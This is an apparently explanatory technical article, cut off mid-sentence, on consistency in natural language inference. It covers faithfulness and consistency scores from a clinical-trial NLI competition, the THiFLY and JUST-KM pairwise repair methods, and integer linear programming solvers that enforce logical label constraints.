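The model gives the original and the paraphrase the same verdict in the first and third rows, so consistency is 2/3. The third row counts even though both verdicts are wrong. Faithfulness leaves out the third row because the model misjudged the original. Of the other two rows, only the first has a different verdict for the contradiction, so faithfulness is 1/2.

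A model that always answers entailment never changes its verdict, so its consistency is 1 and its faithfulness is 0. A model that always answers contradiction also has a consistency of 1. But if every change of label is from true to false, its faithfulness can't be calculated, because it judges none of the true originals correctly.

These measures depend on correct labels for the altered statements, and the rewriting instructions raise some doubts about those labels. One instruction asked ChatGPT for paraphrases but gave examples that were not equivalent, such as turning the statement that a trial "does not specify an age range" into one that patients aged 30 to 60 can be eligible. The second statement follows from the first, but not the other way round. If a trial accepts patients aged 18 to 65, the first is false and the second is true, so the correct label should change.

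The contradictions have a similar problem. Jullien and colleagues label all 1,500 rephrased contradictions as false because each contradicts its original, which follows only if the original is true. A statement that contradicts a false one may be true or false. The human reviewers may have removed such cases.

### The 2024 scores and their correction

The highest scores originally published were 0.95 for faithfulness, from a team using GPT-4, and 0.81 for consistency, from a team using SOLAR. The organizers later found that their code for consistency had calculated accuracy, because it compared the verdicts with the gold labels instead of with the verdicts on the original statements. They published new scores in an *Erratum*.

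| Team and model | F1 on originals | Faithfulness | Consistency, as first published | Consistency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| NYCU-NLP, SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| iML, SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Concordia University, BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The most consistent entry is now Concordia University's, which hardly ever changed its verdict when a statement's meaning changed. Its F1 of 0.66 is almost exactly what a system would get by always answering "entailment".

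Its first published consistency score of 0.39 fits this explanation too. The consistency formula selects cases by label, so it also includes rewrites of false statements that remain false. If half of each type of alteration started from a true statement, the formula covers 4,112 statements, of which 1,612 are true. A model that always answered entailment would be right on 39% of them.

In *CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Marks, Davari and Kosseim (2024) of the Concordia team report that their method ranked first in faithfulness but lowered F1. That does not match this row of the organizers' table, so the team may have intended something quite different.

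The *Erratum* states that the competition's overall conclusions remain unchanged, but the correction reverses one finding. The organizers had reported average faithfulness of 0.719 and consistency of 0.67. The corrected average consistency is 0.776, so the entries were on average better at keeping a verdict than at changing it. Among the ten entries with the highest F1, faithfulness is still slightly higher than consistency, at 0.835 compared with 0.806.

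The two measures revealed differences that F1 did not show. Entries using GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.77, almost the same as the 0.76 for entries using DeBERTa, a much smaller model. But the GPT-4 entries had an average faithfulness of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for the DeBERTa entries. Jullien and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have fitted patterns in the original data too closely.

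High faithfulness can also be misleading. Since the rephrased contradictions are all labeled false, a model can score well by answering contradiction more often when the wording changes. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues raise this possibility for their own system. Adding two solved examples to the prompt lowered SOLAR's faithfulness from 0.90 to 0.83 but raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.71. The model handled contradictions much better than paraphrases, and the researchers concluded that it tended to treat any difference in wording as a contradiction. Its answer even changed when they wrote HER2, the abbreviation for a protein, in lowercase.

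### Changing the words but not the meaning

Models trained on general text also change their verdicts when only the wording changes. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested six NLI models trained on MultiNLI. They had a language model rewrite each hypothesis, for example changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face", and kept a rewrite only if the NLI model being tested judged that each version entailed the other. Two annotators checked 100 rewrites and found 99 equivalent.

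Each original hypothesis had five rewrites, and the researchers used only hypotheses that the model had judged correctly. They counted a case as a failure if at least one rewrite changed the verdict. On average, this happened in 12.9% of cases on MultiNLI and in 23.7% on SNLI and ANLI, which the models had not trained on. The rate per rewrite is lower, and would be 2.6% on MultiNLI if only one of the five rewrites changed the verdict in each failed case.

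These failures are logical conflicts because the models judged the two versions equivalent but still gave them different labels. In the clinical trial pairs, models made the opposite mistake, giving both statements the same label although a small change had reversed the correct one.

### Newer results on clinical trials

The 2024 scores no longer show what current models can do, since GPT-4 and SOLAR are several generations old. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested newer models on NLI4CT with several prompt types. Prompt type explained 44% of the variation in F1 after the researchers controlled for model choice and additional training. Different prompts also helped with different kinds of reasoning. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

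In the same study, comparing quantities was among the easiest kinds of reasoning, with an average F1 of at least 0.653, while deriving a quantity was the hardest. Results on derivation depended strongly on model size, and additional training helped little.

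## Comparing two statements before judging either: joint inference on clinical trial reports

Two teams in the 2023 clinical trial competition tried to stop their models from giving both statements in a pair the same verdict. Each team scored the statements separately and then had a second model compare them. THiFLY, built by Zhou and colleagues, won the competition with an F1 of 0.856. Without the comparison, its F1 was 0.776. It is uncertain how much of this gain would carry over to other data, because the experts who built the dataset wrote one true and one false statement for most premises.

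### Separate scores

THiFLY first scores each statement on its own, using four kinds of model. Three are versions of a network built on BioLinkBERT, a BERT-like model trained on biomedical papers and the links between them. This network condenses each sentence of the report into one vector and then relates the vectors to each other, because checking a statement often takes several lines of the report. The fourth is SciFive, included to handle numbers.

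Zhou and colleagues trained each kind of model ten times. They divided the 1,900 training and development statements into ten parts, and each time they held out a different part to choose the best saved version and trained on the other nine. The system averages the probabilities from all 40 models to give each statement a score p, the estimated probability that the report entails it.

### A second network that compares statements

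The second network reads two statements and their premise as one sequence. It predicts whether the statements have the same label, but not which label that is. THiFLY Research's published code trains this network separately and combines its predictions with the finished scores, so the method is a post-hoc repair.

Training the second network required pairs with the same label as well as pairs with different labels, but the dataset had almost none with the same label. Zhou and colleagues made some by back-translation, translating each statement into Chinese and back into English to produce a reworded copy that should mean the same. For a true statement S1, a false statement S2 and their copies S1′ and S2′, the network was trained on four examples.

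| First statement | Second statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1′ | Same label |
| S2 | S2′ | Same label |
| S1 | S2 | Different labels |
| S2 | S1 | Different labels |

### The averaging formula

Suppose n statements share a premise. Let s_ij be 1 if the network gives a probability above 0.5 that statements i and j have the same label, and 0 otherwise. A statement always has the same label as itself, so s_ii is 1. The new score of statement i is

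new p_i = (1/n) · Σ_j [s_ij · p_j + (1 − s_ij) · (1 − p_j)]

Each statement with the same predicted label contributes its score, and each statement with the opposite label contributes one minus its score. The formula doesn't include the network's confidence, so a label predicted with probability 0.51 counts as much as one predicted with probability 0.99.

For two statements that the network predicts to have different labels, the formula becomes

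new p1 = (p1 + 1 − p2) / 2

new p2 = (p2 + 1 − p1) / 2

If exactly one of the statements is true, their probabilities should add up to 1. The formula achieves this by changing both scores by the same amount. Scores of 0.90 and 0.70 add up to 1.60, 0.60 too much, so each score falls by 0.30, to 0.60 and 0.40. THiFLY marks a statement as entailed if its final score is above 0.57, so it accepts the first statement and rejects the second, although both original scores were above the threshold.

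THiFLY's threshold sometimes gives both statements the same label even though its second network has predicted different ones. For example, scores of 0.62 and 0.60 become 0.51 and 0.49, which are both below 0.57, so THiFLY labels both statements as contradictions. The labels differ only if the original scores are more than 0.14 apart, because (1 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.57. The table shows the labels this threshold gives before and after the adjustment, with E for entailment and C for contradiction.

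| Separate scores | Separate verdicts | Adjusted scores | Final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.70 | Both E | 0.60 and 0.40 | E and C |
| 0.62 and 0.60 | Both E | 0.51 and 0.49 | Both C |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | E and C | 0.55 and 0.45 | Both C |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | Both C | 0.60 and 0.40 | E and C |

In the third row, the separate verdicts differed, and the adjustment made them the same. Zhou and colleagues describe the two-statement case more simply, saying that the statement with the more confident prediction keeps its verdict and the other statement's verdict changes. Their description would be accurate if the threshold were 0.5.

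Comparing scores can help because the two statements share the whole premise and nearly all their words. If something in the report pushes a model toward entailment, it tends to raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this effect. A model can be wrong about one of the statements and still score the true one higher. But subtraction doesn't remove the effect of cues in the words that the experts changed. BERT ordered more pairs correctly than incorrectly without seeing any reports, so part of the benefit could come from such cues.

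### From 118 errors to 72

The published precision and recall are enough to count THiFLY's errors, since 250 of the 500 test statements are true. When it judged statements separately, its recall was 0.816, so it found 204 true statements and missed 46. Its precision was 0.739, so it gave about 276 entailment verdicts, 72 of them wrong, which brings the total to 118 errors. When it compared statements first, recall and precision were both 0.856. It found 214 true statements, missed 36 and wrongly accepted 36 false ones, for a total of 72 errors.

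The same calculation works for the weaker systems that Zhou and colleagues tested. The results for SciFive and BioLinkBERT alone are averages over ten trained copies of each model.

| System | F1, separate | F1, compared | Errors, separate | Errors, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THiFLY | 0.776 | 0.856 | 118 | 72 |
| THiFLY without SciFive | 0.753 | 0.844 | 130 | 78 |
| SciFive alone | 0.747 | 0.801 | 133 | 100 |
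| BioLinkBERT alone | 0.693 | 0.768 | 158 | 116 |

Adding the comparison improved every system. BioLinkBERT with the comparison made 116 errors, slightly fewer than the full set of 40 models made without it. Removing SciFive lowered the system's F1 by 2.3 points without the comparison and by 1.2 points with it.

Precision and recall are equal after the comparison because each of the 250 pairs contains one true and one false statement, and the system accepts exactly one statement per pair. It therefore gives 250 entailment verdicts, the same as the number of true statements, and whenever it misses a true statement, it accepts a false one. F1 and accuracy also equal this shared value.

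Equal totals don't prove that THiFLY gave different labels to the two statements in every pair, since a pair with two entailment verdicts can offset a pair with none. SciFive alone gave about 252 entailment verdicts after the comparison. If the network predicts that two statements have different labels, they can't both end up with scores above 0.57. So if the test set consists only of pairs, the network must have predicted "same label" at least twice.

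Without comparing statements, THiFLY would have come third rather than first, with an F1 of 0.776 behind Saama AI Research's 0.834 and Sebis's 0.798. In their report on the 2024 competition, Jullien and colleagues call its best F1 of 0.80 a decline from the earlier 0.856, without mentioning that the earlier score came from comparing statements. The 2024 score is slightly higher than THiFLY's 0.776 for separate judgments, though still lower than Saama's 0.834.

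Comparing THiFLY with people would be misleading for a similar reason. The volunteers recruited by Jullien and colleagues matched 85% of the gold labels, close to THiFLY's 85.6%. But they judged a random sample of 100 of the 500 test statements, so each statement had only about a 20% chance of appearing with its partner. The volunteers therefore had to judge most statements without the partner, which THiFLY had.

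### Forced assignment in JUST-KM

JUST-KM, by Alissa and Abdulah, uses a stricter rule. One RoBERTa model judges each statement against the evidence and marks it as entailed if the probability is above 0.40. A second RoBERTa model, trained partly on statements with opposite labels, checks whether the two statements contradict each other. If they do, JUST-KM labels the higher-scoring statement as entailment and the other as contradiction, whatever the scores are. If it found a contradiction between statements scoring 0.62 and 0.60, JUST-KM would accept the first, while THiFLY would reject both.

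The gain was much smaller than THiFLY's. F1 rose from 0.661 with a single RoBERTa model to 0.670 with the combined system. Even this difference may not come from the forced assignment, because Alissa and Abdulah tuned the combined system's settings further after it had given the best result.

JUST-KM's scores also suggest that it rarely split a pair. Its recall of 0.912 and precision of 0.529 in the competition results imply 431 entailment verdicts and only 69 contradiction verdicts. Every split pair contains one contradiction verdict, so if the test set consists of 250 pairs, JUST-KM split at most 69 of them and accepted both statements in at least 181. Its accuracy was 55%.

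Either the second model rarely detected a contradiction or the program often failed to find a statement's partner. Alissa and Abdulah matched statements that had the same report section and evidence lines but opposite labels. That can't work when the labels are unknown, and they don't describe how they matched the test statements. The first model was also limited to 64 word pieces for the statement and evidence together, so it probably lost some of the evidence it needed.

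F1 can obscure the effect of forced assignment. If a system accepts every statement and a program then splits each pair by coin toss, accepting one statement and rejecting the other, accuracy stays at 50% on average, but F1 falls from 0.667 to about 0.5. A system that splits every pair must split more than two thirds of them correctly to beat the F1 of a system that accepts everything.

### The organizers' objection

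In their report on the 2023 competition, Jullien and colleagues object that both systems rely heavily on knowing that only one statement in each pair is true. They warn that the approach "may generalize poorly where this knowledge is unavailable". (They also give THiFLY's gain as "+0.8 F1", which must be a misprint for 0.08: F1 can't exceed 1, and their own results list a final score of 0.856.)

A similar problem had already arisen with QNLI, a task in the GLUE collection of language tests that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) turned this into a ranking task, where the model must score a sentence with the answer above one without it. The paper reports a significant gain in accuracy over judging each sentence separately.

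Other teams adopted the ranking method. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, used it for its QNLI competition entry, but notes that ranking makes the task much easier and that the results are not directly comparable with BERT's. For a fair comparison, it also reports development-set results from judging each pair separately. A single RoBERTa model scored 94.7% this way, while an ensemble that ranked sentences scored 98.9% on the test set. On MultiNLI, where both the single model and the ensemble judged each pair separately, the scores were 90.2% and 90.8%. Most of the four-point difference on QNLI therefore probably came from ranking, not from combining several models.

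Zhou and colleagues likewise report their results with and without the comparison, so readers can see how much it contributed. They also argue that the comparison is useful in practice, because someone may ask a system several questions about the same trial report, and the answers should not conflict.

But users' questions don't come in pairs with exactly one true statement. Even the paper's own example of exclusive statements allows both to be false. One says that heart-related adverse events occurred in both trials, and the other that they occurred only in the secondary trial, so both are false if the secondary trial had no such events. Suppose the models correctly give the statements low scores of 0.30 and 0.10, but the second network predicts that their labels differ. The adjusted scores are then 0.60 and 0.40, so THiFLY wrongly reports heart-related events in both trials.

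A third label, like neutral in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, would cause further problems. If a report doesn't mention heart-related events, both statements could be neutral. Knowing that two labels differ would also be much less informative, since one statement could be neutral and the other either entailed or contradicted. And 1 − p would be the probability of contradiction or neutral, rather than of contradiction alone.

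The formula has problems with larger groups too. Three statements can be mutually exclusive, such as claims that a treatment cycle lasts 14, 21 or 28 days, but with only two labels, at least two of the statements must share one. If the network still predicts a different label for each pair, scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.47, 0.40 and 0.33, and THiFLY rejects all three. In a group of n statements, each statement's own score also counts for only 1/n of its new score, or about 6% for a contract with 17 hypotheses, as in ContractNLI.

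The verdict on a statement also depends on what else the user has asked. A statement that scores 0.60 is judged entailed if it is the only one. If the user then asks about a second statement that scores 0.70, and the network predicts that the two have different labels, the first statement's score falls to 0.45 and its verdict changes, even though the trial report is the same.

### Whether the second network learned the relation

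One could argue in THiFLY's defense that the system is not given the information that the labels differ. The second network predicts this from the two statements and the report, and the formula can also handle statements with the same label. On a collection with both kinds of pair, the network would predict "same label" more often.

The design allows for this, but the training data give little reason to expect it. Nearly all the original pairs had different labels, and every pair with the same label consisted of a statement and its back-translated copy. To get the training examples right, the network only had to distinguish a rewording from an edit that changed the meaning. It may even have learned to recognize the style of machine translation. It had no examples of two statements that make different claims but are both true or both false.

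The trial report that lists no cases of diarrhea in one group and 32 in the other supports both "A total of 32 patients had diarrhea" and "No patient in the first group had diarrhea", although the two statements differ in meaning. If the network predicts "different labels" because of that difference, the correct scores of 0.90 and 0.80 fall to 0.55 and 0.45, and THiFLY wrongly rejects both statements.

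The network did start from a version of BioLinkBERT already trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so it may have kept some ability to recognize real contradictions. The competition can't show whether it did. If the test set consists of true-false pairs, a perfect network always answers "different labels", and a program could do the same without reading the statements. Zhou and colleagues report neither the network's accuracy nor a comparison with such a program. ContractNLI would allow a better test, because some hypotheses about the same contract share a label.

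### When forcing different verdicts helps

Suppose every pair contains exactly one true statement. Let f be the share of pairs in which a model gives both statements the same verdict, and let q be the share of those pairs in which the true statement scores higher. A program accepts the higher-scoring statement in each of these pairs and rejects the other.

Before the change, each of these pairs has exactly one correct verdict. Afterwards, a pair has two correct verdicts if the true statement scored higher, and none if it scored lower. The average number of correct verdicts per pair therefore changes from 1 to 2q, a gain of 2q − 1. Only a share f of the pairs is affected, and each pair contains two statements, so accuracy changes by

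f · (2q − 1) / 2 = f(q − ½)

If a model gives the same verdict in 40% of pairs and orders 75% of those correctly, accuracy rises by 0.4 · 0.25, or 10 points. If it orders only half of them correctly, accuracy doesn't change, however many conflicts the program removes. Below one half, forcing lowers accuracy. A high f is therefore not enough, because a model that can't detect the edited word will give many pairs the same verdict but order them almost at random.

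THiFLY's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.6%, so f(q − ½) was 0.092. Suppose the test set has 250 true-false pairs and THiFLY ended up accepting the higher-scoring statement in each. Then THiFLY initially gave both statements the same verdict in between 46 and 118 pairs. The upper limit is 118 because each of these pairs contained one of the 118 original errors. The lower limit is 46 because THiFLY gained 46 correct verdicts and could gain at most one per pair.

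With 118 such pairs, q would be about 69%, with the program correcting 82 pairs and making both verdicts wrong in the other 36. With 46 pairs, q would be 100%. Coin tosses would almost never do this well in either case, so THiFLY's scores carried information about which statement was true, even where it gave both the same verdict.

Outside such a dataset, some of the pairs that a program splits will not contain exactly one true statement. The earlier formula for the average gain per changed case, 2rs − 1, covers pairs in which both statements were correctly accepted. Here r is the share of supposed conflicts that are real, and s corresponds to q. If every pair has one true and one false statement, r is 1 and any q above one half helps. If only 60% of the supposed conflicts are real, q must be above 83% for the changes to help on average.

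A more careful rule would help when two statements cannot both be true but can both be false. It would change the verdicts only when a model labels both statements as entailments, and would keep two contradiction verdicts. THiFLY and JUST-KM can change one of those contradictions to an entailment. This helped on the competition data because one of the two statements was always true.

### Errors in pairs, and abstaining instead

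When a system must give different verdicts on the two statements in a true-false pair, it gets both right or both wrong, so its errors come in twos. If THiFLY gave different verdicts on all 250 pairs, its 72 remaining errors came from 36 pairs with both verdicts reversed.

Such errors are hard to notice. If a system accepts both that heart-related events occurred in both trials and that they occurred only in the secondary trial, a doctor can see the contradiction and check the report. If the system accepts only the second statement when the events in fact occurred in both trials, both of its answers are wrong, but they are consistent and seem to confirm each other.

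Adjusting the scores for a complementary pair so that they add up to 1 also removes the warning of a conflict. The original scores may add up to 1.6 or 0.4, and the distance from 1 shows how badly they conflict. After the adjustment, separate scores of 0.95 and 0.75 give the same result as 0.60 and 0.40, although only the first pair was in conflict. A system could keep the original scores and show the conflict to the user, but THiFLY's final output is just a label for each statement.

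A system can abstain when its verdicts conflict and leave those statements to a person. A similar approach in question answering is called selective answering. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022), which uses NLI models to check answers, reports accuracy at 20% and 50% coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers.

How well abstaining would have worked for THiFLY depends on how many pairs originally had the same verdict. The published scores show only that this number is between 46 and 118. The table covers both limits and one value in between, under the same assumptions as before.

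| Pairs with the same verdict | True statement scored higher (q) | Statements still judged | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| 80 | 79% | 68% | 89% |
| 118 | 69% | 53% | 100% |

Forcing gave an accuracy of 85.6% on all the statements. In the first row, abstaining would have been a poor choice because it would have withheld exactly the pairs that forcing got right and kept 36 reversed pairs that showed no conflict. In the last row, every error would have been in a pair with a visible conflict, so abstaining would have removed all the errors but left almost half the statements unjudged.

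The choice also depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1, a wrong one costs k, and abstaining is worth 0. For a true-false pair with identical verdicts, the average values are

force different verdicts: 2q − 2k(1 − q)

leave the verdicts alone: 1 − k

abstain on both: 0

Forcing is better than leaving the verdicts alone whenever q is above one half, whatever k is. But it is better than abstaining only if q is above k / (1 + k). If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, k is 3 and q must be above 75%. THiFLY's q was between 69% and 100%, so we can't tell from its published scores whether forcing would have been better than abstaining when k is 3.

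## Choosing the best set of labels under rules: integer linear programming

THiFLY's averaging formula fails when three statements exclude each other, and it cannot handle a neutral label. Integer linear programming (ILP) handles both cases. It turns each possible label into a yes/no choice, writes the consistency rules as constraints, and searches for the permitted combination with the highest total score. *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook* (Srikumar and Roth, 2023) traces the method's use in language processing to 2004, when researchers applied it to information extraction and machine translation.

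### From labels to inequalities

Each hypothesis gets three variables, one for each label. For a hypothesis H1, e1 is 1 if the program chooses entailment and 0 if it doesn't, and n1 and c1 do the same for neutral and contradiction. Since a hypothesis has exactly one label,

e1 + n1 + c1 = 1

A second hypothesis H2 has the variables e2, n2 and c2 and the same constraint. The program then maximizes the total score of the chosen labels, where each label's score is usually the logarithm of the model's probability for it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program looks for the combination of labels with the highest product.

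The rule "if a, then b" becomes the constraint a ≤ b, which fails only when a is 1 and b is 0. Each relation between two hypotheses on the same premise needs two such constraints.

| Relation between H1 and H2 | Constraints |
|---|---|
| H1 entails H2 | e1 ≤ e2 and c2 ≤ c1 |
| Mutually exclusive, not complementary | e1 ≤ c2 and e2 ≤ c1 |
| Complementary | e1 = c2 and e2 = c1 |

A rule with two conditions takes one more step. "If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z" becomes

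c(P, Z) ≥ e(P, H) + c(H, Z) − 1

The right-hand side is 1 only if both conditions hold, and then c(P, Z) must be 1 too. Srikumar and Roth show that any condition on true-or-false choices can be translated into inequalities like these.

Two hypotheses have only nine combinations of labels, so a program can check them all. With 17 hypotheses, as in ContractNLI, there are about 129 million combinations. Integer programming is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large problem quickly, but Srikumar and Roth note that commercial solvers are often fast in practice.

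They also describe a test of the rules. A researcher fixes the variables to the gold labels of the training data and runs the solver. If it finds no permitted solution for some example, the rules don't fit the data. The symmetry rule for contradiction would fail this test on SICK because 611 pairs have labels that break it.

### A conflict that the rule settles, and a retreat to neutral

Suppose H1 and H2 are mutually exclusive. A model gives H1 probabilities of 0.6 for entailment, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. For H2, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If each hypothesis is judged separately, both are labeled entailment. The table shows the product of the two probabilities for each combination of labels, with H1's label first. It also includes a case where both hypotheses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05.

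| Verdicts | Permitted? | 0.6/0.3/0.1 and 0.5/0.1/0.4 | 0.5/0.45/0.05 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E–E | No | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| E–N | No | 0.060 | 0.225 |
| N–E | No | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| E–C | Yes | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| C–E | Yes | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| N–N | Yes | 0.030 | 0.203 |
| N–C | Yes | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| C–N | Yes | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| C–C | Yes | 0.040 | 0.003 |

In the first case, the best permitted combination is E–C. H1 stays entailed, and H2 switches to contradiction, its second most likely label.

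In the second case, the model assigns contradiction a probability of only 0.05 for either hypothesis. Keeping one entailment label would force the other hypothesis to be labeled a contradiction. Labeling both neutral lowers the total score much less, so the solver changes both labels, even though entailment was the most probable label for each.

This can be the right answer. If the premise is "The dogs are resting", "The dogs are sitting" and "The dogs are lying down" are both neutral, though a model might well favor entailment for each. But if the premise is "The dogs are stretched out on the floor", the first hypothesis is contradicted and the second is entailed. In that case, one of the original labels was correct, and both are wrong after the repair.

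When both hypotheses have the same probabilities e, n and c, with entailment the most likely, the solver prefers N–N to E–C whenever

n² > e · c

This condition can hold even when the model is confident. If e is 0.95, n is 0.049 and c is 0.001, then n² is 0.0024 and e · c is 0.00095, so two entailment verdicts at 95% both become neutral. This happens because the logarithm heavily penalizes a label with a probability of 0.001. If the program added up the probabilities themselves, E–C would win by 0.951 to 0.098, and N–N would win only when n is above one third. The choice of score therefore affects how often a solver changes labels to neutral. The training penalties of Li and colleagues also pushed BERT towards neutral, but the solver doesn't change the model.

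ILP can also handle a hypothesis split into claims. Srikanth and Rudinger computed the verdict on the whole hypothesis from the verdicts on its claims, which lowered accuracy for all six models. A solver can instead choose all the verdicts together, taking the consistent set whose probabilities have the highest product. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 for the whole hypothesis, 0.95 for each of two claims and 0.45 for a third, and gives neutral 0.08 for the whole hypothesis and 0.55 for the third claim. Computing from the claims makes the whole hypothesis neutral, and the probabilities of those verdicts have a product of 0.04. Entailment throughout has a product of 0.37, so the solver keeps the model's verdict on the whole hypothesis and changes its verdict on the third claim to entailment.

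### When the relation between the hypotheses is a prediction

These examples take as given that H1 and H2 exclude each other. Sometimes such a relation is general knowledge. For example, *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, a 2026 paper on extracting facts from documents with language models, uses the rule that a place lies in only one country. More often, an NLI model has to predict the relation from the two sentences.

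The prediction can become another variable. Let x be 1 if the program treats the hypotheses as exclusive. The constraints become

e1 + x − 1 ≤ c2

e2 + x − 1 ≤ c1

If x is 0, they have no effect. The solver can now resolve a conflict either by changing a verdict or by labeling the hypotheses compatible.

Suppose the NLI model gives contradiction between the hypotheses a probability of r and neutral a probability of 1 − r. In the first example, the solver compares 0.24 · r for E–C with 0.30 · (1 − r) for keeping both entailments, so it changes the verdict on H2 only if r is above 0.56. In the second example, r must be above 0.55. If both hypotheses have probabilities of 0.95 for entailment, 0.04 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, r must be above 0.99. Confident verdicts can therefore override a doubtful relation between the hypotheses, which protects against some false rules.

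A program that fixes the predicted relation before running the solver loses this protection because, like THiFLY's formula, it ignores the model's confidence in the relation. Even when x is a variable, the solver guarantees only that its verdicts agree with the relation it chose, so a false relation predicted with high confidence can still make the solver change a correct verdict.

### The GLUECons experiment

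In *GLUECons*, Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023) tested ILP on natural language inference, one of their nine tasks with logical constraints. They trained the smaller RoBERTa model on SNLI, once with all the training data and once with 10% of it. The paper describes four rules on symmetry and transitivity, taken from Minervini and Riedel, and its appendix also lists the rule that every sentence entails itself.

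The researchers compared the solver with two training methods that penalize violations. The primal-dual method gives each rule a weight and increases that weight while the model's predictions break the rule. Sampling loss draws random combinations of labels from the model's probabilities and trains the model to give higher probability to those that satisfy the rules.

They measured accuracy on the SNLI test set and on a 1,000-pair adversarial set, which Minervini and Riedel built by using ESIM to find pairs with conflicting predictions.

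| Method | SNLI, all data | Adversarial, all data | SNLI, 10% of data | Adversarial, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 89.65% | 71.60% | 88.16% | 69.90% |
| Solver | 90.11% | 80.25% | 88.65% | 77.35% |
| Primal-dual | 90.04% | 73.50% | 88.38% | 70.05% |
| Primal-dual and solver | 90.04% | 79.05% | 88.38% | 79.90% |
| Sampling loss | 90.11% | 74.55% | 88.19% | 68.65% |
| Sampling loss and solver | 90.26% | 82.20% | 88.26% | 76.30% |

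Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues found no significant improvement from either penalty alone. With all the training data, adding the solver raised accuracy on the adversarial set by about 6 to 8 points for the models trained with penalties and by almost 9 for plain RoBERTa. The solver took about 4 milliseconds per example, compared with about 11 for the model.

The researchers suggest that the penalties had little effect because the model broke the rules in only 5% of cases to begin with. However, the paper's summary table lists this rate as 9.5%, falling to 7.3% with primal-dual training and 5.0% with sampling loss. Both the 5% and 9.5% figures are shares of all predictions, so they aren't comparable with conditional rates such as BERT's 60%.

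The summary table also gives a different starting accuracy, 74.0% instead of 71.6%. The solver's gain there is nearly the same, at 8.9 points, but the solver alone ranks first, whereas the combination with sampling loss ranks first in the detailed table. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the solver helped on this set, but not that training with penalties makes the solver work better.

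### Why a set chosen for violations favors the solver

On the ordinary SNLI test set, the solver raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points for plain RoBERTa and 0.15 with sampling loss, but made no difference with the primal-dual method. The test set has about 10,000 pairs, so the largest gain is roughly 45 more correct labels.

A solver can correct a label only if a rule links it to another label. The GLUECons rules apply when a sentence is the hypothesis of one pair and the premise of another, as when the same two sentences appear in both orders. Such overlap is rare in the ordinary data because the SNLI workers wrote new hypotheses for each caption. In the adversarial set, every pair appears with its swapped copy, so the symmetry rules apply to every pair.

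Selecting pairs this way also makes conflicts more common in the set, and pairs chosen with ESIM tend to be hard for other models too. From SNLI to this set, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 60.9% for DAM and from 89.65% to 71.6% for RoBERTa. People labeled the swapped pairs, so the gold labels should nearly always follow the rules, which makes a conflict a reliable sign of an error.

The size of the set roughly limits how much the solver could improve accuracy on ordinary data. The set contains 2,000 examples, counting both orders, and the solver raised plain RoBERTa's correct verdicts from 1,432 to 1,605. If all 173 additional correct verdicts were on pairs in their original order, and the solver changed nothing in the rest of the SNLI test set, ordinary accuracy would still rise by less than two points.

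A stronger model achieved much of the improvement without any rules. On this set, ESIM scored 60.8%, and 73.3% after Minervini and Riedel trained it against the rules, while RoBERTa scored 71.6% without them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about mutually exclusive hypotheses on one premise, because none of the listed rules covers them. The list omits "if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z", the transitivity rule that BERT broke most often in 2019.

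### Why violations disappear but errors remain

An ILP solver returns only label combinations that meet every constraint, so the violation rate is always zero. When several hypotheses share a premise, a permitted combination always exists, because labeling every hypothesis neutral satisfies all the constraints in the first table of this section.

The solver has no such control over accuracy, since its only information about the right answer is the model's scores. In one GLUECons task, a network had to read handwritten digits after learning only from the sums of pairs of digits. Without training on the rule that the two digits must add up to the given sum, it was right 9.0% of the time, about as often as guessing. Adding the solver lowered this to 6.9%. Using the same rule during training raised accuracy above 98%, so the rule was informative, but the network trained without it produced no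 useful scores for the solver to combine with the rule.

If the gold labels always obey the rules, the solver can't reduce the share of sets whose verdicts are all correct, because it changes only sets that break the rules, and those must already contain an error. It can still reduce the share of individual verdicts that are correct, because it may change the wrong verdict. For example, if the correct labels are C–E and the solver changes E–E to E–C, the number of correct verdicts falls from one to zero.

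Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, analyze how a strict rule changes a model's loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct labels. The rule removes the forbidden combinations and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so the loss can't rise if the correct labels never break the rule. In the same example, the permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.49, so the probability of the correct C–E rises from 0.05 to about 0.10. The loss falls by −ln 0.49, or 0.71, even though the solver's final answer is now wrong on both hypotheses.

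For rules that the gold labels sometimes break, Wang and colleagues study a softer method that subtracts a price μ from the score of any forbidden combination:

adjusted score = score − μ, if the labels break the rule

In the two numerical examples above, a price of 0.23 is enough to make the solver abandon E–E. Some positive price lowers the average loss if and only if

V(model) > V(gold)

V(model) is the average probability that the model gives to forbidden combinations, and V(gold) is the share of cases where the gold labels break the rule. Suppose these are 10% and 2%. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss falls by at least

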